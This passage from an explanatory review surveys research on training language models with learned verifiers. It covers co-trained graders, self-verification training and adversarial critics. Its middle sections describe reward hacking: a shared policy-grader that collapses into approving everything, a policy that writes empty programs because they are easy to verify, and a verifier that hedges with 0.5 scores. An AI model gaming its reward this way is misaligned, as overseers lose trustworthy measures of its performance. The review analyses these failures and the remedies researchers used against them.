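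When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier, most of the benefit disappeared. The policy's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, slightly below the 65.1% that TTRL reached without any verifier. The updated verifiers also improved on RewardBench, an outside test with its own labels. One 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier rose from 58.6 to 70.0 on the mathematics part. These gains make it less likely that the model had only learned to agree with itself.

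Balancing the labels may be important. In another run, the researchers combined majority labels with an existing training method that didn't balance them. The verifier learned to reject nearly everything, and the model's final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. The researchers suggest that solutions with the majority answer were too alike, so the model learned mainly from the more varied wrong ones. But CoVerRL also uses a different optimisation algorithm, so balance may not be the whole explanation.

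A verifier can do worse when trained on old outputs, even if the labels are perfect. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and compare pairs of them, using tests to determine the true results. Models trained to compare programs from the current policy did better on all three coding benchmarks than models trained to compare programs written before training began. Both kinds of model kept training as verifiers, so the difference came from the programs they compared.

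### Learning to solve and learning to verify

If learning to solve problems also taught a model to check solutions, a developer could use the latest policy as its own grader. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one copy for solving mathematics problems and another only for judging whether its own solutions were correct. An answer key supplied the labels for both.

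The researchers tested checking on another model's solutions, and solving on six benchmarks:

| Model | Checking: before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Solving: trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Learning to solve problems barely improved the two smaller models' ability to verify solutions, or made it worse. Learning to verify produced about as good a solver as learning to solve did, with much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 1,150 tokens per problem after learning to verify and about 4,460 after learning to solve.

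A likely reason is that a model often has to work through a problem to judge a solution, so it practises solving as well. A model trained only on solving gets no reward for recognising a mistake after it has given its answer.

The asymmetry was much weaker for the largest model, whose checking improved by 4.4 points from learning to solve and 5.0 from learning to verify. It may disappear in stronger models. The experiments covered only mathematics and small models from one family. Other Qwen models have improved under random rewards, so the verification labels may not account for all of the gain in solving.

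All three models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher on average when they alternated between the two kinds of training than when they trained only on solving.

### A shared model that learned to say yes

Using one model as both policy and grader is convenient, but it creates a new way to earn undeserved reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to follow instructions. Another model first turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B then judged its own response against the checklist, and its reward was the share of items it marked as met.

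The model's score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The researchers call this an "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every item whether or not the response meets it.

A little calculus shows how sharing parameters allows this. Let $\theta$ be the shared parameters and $R_\theta(y)$ the score that the model gives to output $y$. The average reward changes with $\theta$ in two ways:

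$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term makes highly scored outputs more common. The second raises the scores of outputs the policy already writes, and is zero when the grader has separate parameters. Both increase the measured reward, and making the grader more lenient is probably easier than writing better responses. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it writes most easily.

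In this experiment, updating the grader was worse than freezing it. When a frozen copy of the original model graded the responses, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as its starting score. Updates helped in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues because agreement between attempts gave the verifier a target other than its own approval.

Dash and colleagues stabilised training in several ways. The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random error. It also trains as a verifier on a fixed set of examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where its votes were clear. The label is positive if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and negative if at most 37.5% are. The trainer leaves out the cases in between.

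The trainer also subtracts a penalty for "yes" votes on responses that failed the checklist as a whole. This counters the drift towards leniency, but it also discourages some deserved approvals, since a response that misses one item may meet all the others. A weaker penalty gave an IFEval score of 75.6%, compared with 74.8% for a stronger one. Adding recent responses to the verifier's training raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

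These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would have prevented the decline that appeared in the unprotected run by step 400. The gain was also small, at about three points. With a separate 20-billion-parameter grader, the same policy had reached 82.4% after 200 steps.

### Empty solutions and safe scores

A shared model can also go wrong when its labels are exact. Singh and colleagues describe a loop in which the policy starts to write empty programs because the verifier can easily tell that they are wrong. On a problem the policy can't solve, an empty program earns no less reward for solving than a serious attempt, which would also fail the tests. But the empty program is trivial to verify, and the shared model earns reward for verifying too.

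Their solution is to train the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program. A policy that writes only empty programs then provides no pairs, so it can't earn reward for verifying.

They also found that the verifier might give every program a score of 0.5. Suppose the verifier's reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the true result, which is either 0 or 1. If it estimates that a program is equally likely to be right or wrong, its expected reward is 0.5 whatever score it gives, and a middle score avoids large errors. The researchers therefore gave no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the true result. A middle score then earns nothing, while a score of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average.

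The paper doesn't measure how often either problem occurred. Both are reasons to look at the policy's outputs as well as the verifier's accuracy, which can rise simply because those outputs have become easier to grade.

### Labels from outside the two models

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, trains a critic alongside the policy and uses an external validator to judge between them. The critic predicts the most likely flaw in an output, and the validator checks only for that flaw. In a biography, the critic might flag the date of birth, and the validator would check the date. For a program, the critic might propose an input expected to make it fail, and the validator would run the program on that input. The critic earns a reward if the flaw is real, and the policy earns one if it isn't.

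The critic therefore gets no reward for inventing an objection, whereas in debate with a frozen judge, a persuasive false objection can win. The policy and critic also can't both gain from an empty output, because the critic could easily point out a real flaw in it. The critic's task gets harder as the policy improves, but each claim can remain fairly easy to check.

But the validator checks only what the critic flags. If both models have learned the same false date, the critic won't flag it and the policy will still get its reward. The method also needs claims that something outside the two models can check, and a date of birth is easier to check than whether an essay is insightful.

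Experts can label outputs where no such validator exists, but usually only a small share of them. The partial audit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* showed that labeling even a small share can help a lot.

DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure can send experts the proofs that its automatic checks couldn't settle, which is an efficient way to resolve known doubts. But a proof whose flaw the verifier never detects passes every check, so it doesn't reach an expert. A developer should therefore also have experts examine a random sample of the proofs that passed. If 2% of those are flawed, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed proof, though the experts still need enough time to find the flaw.
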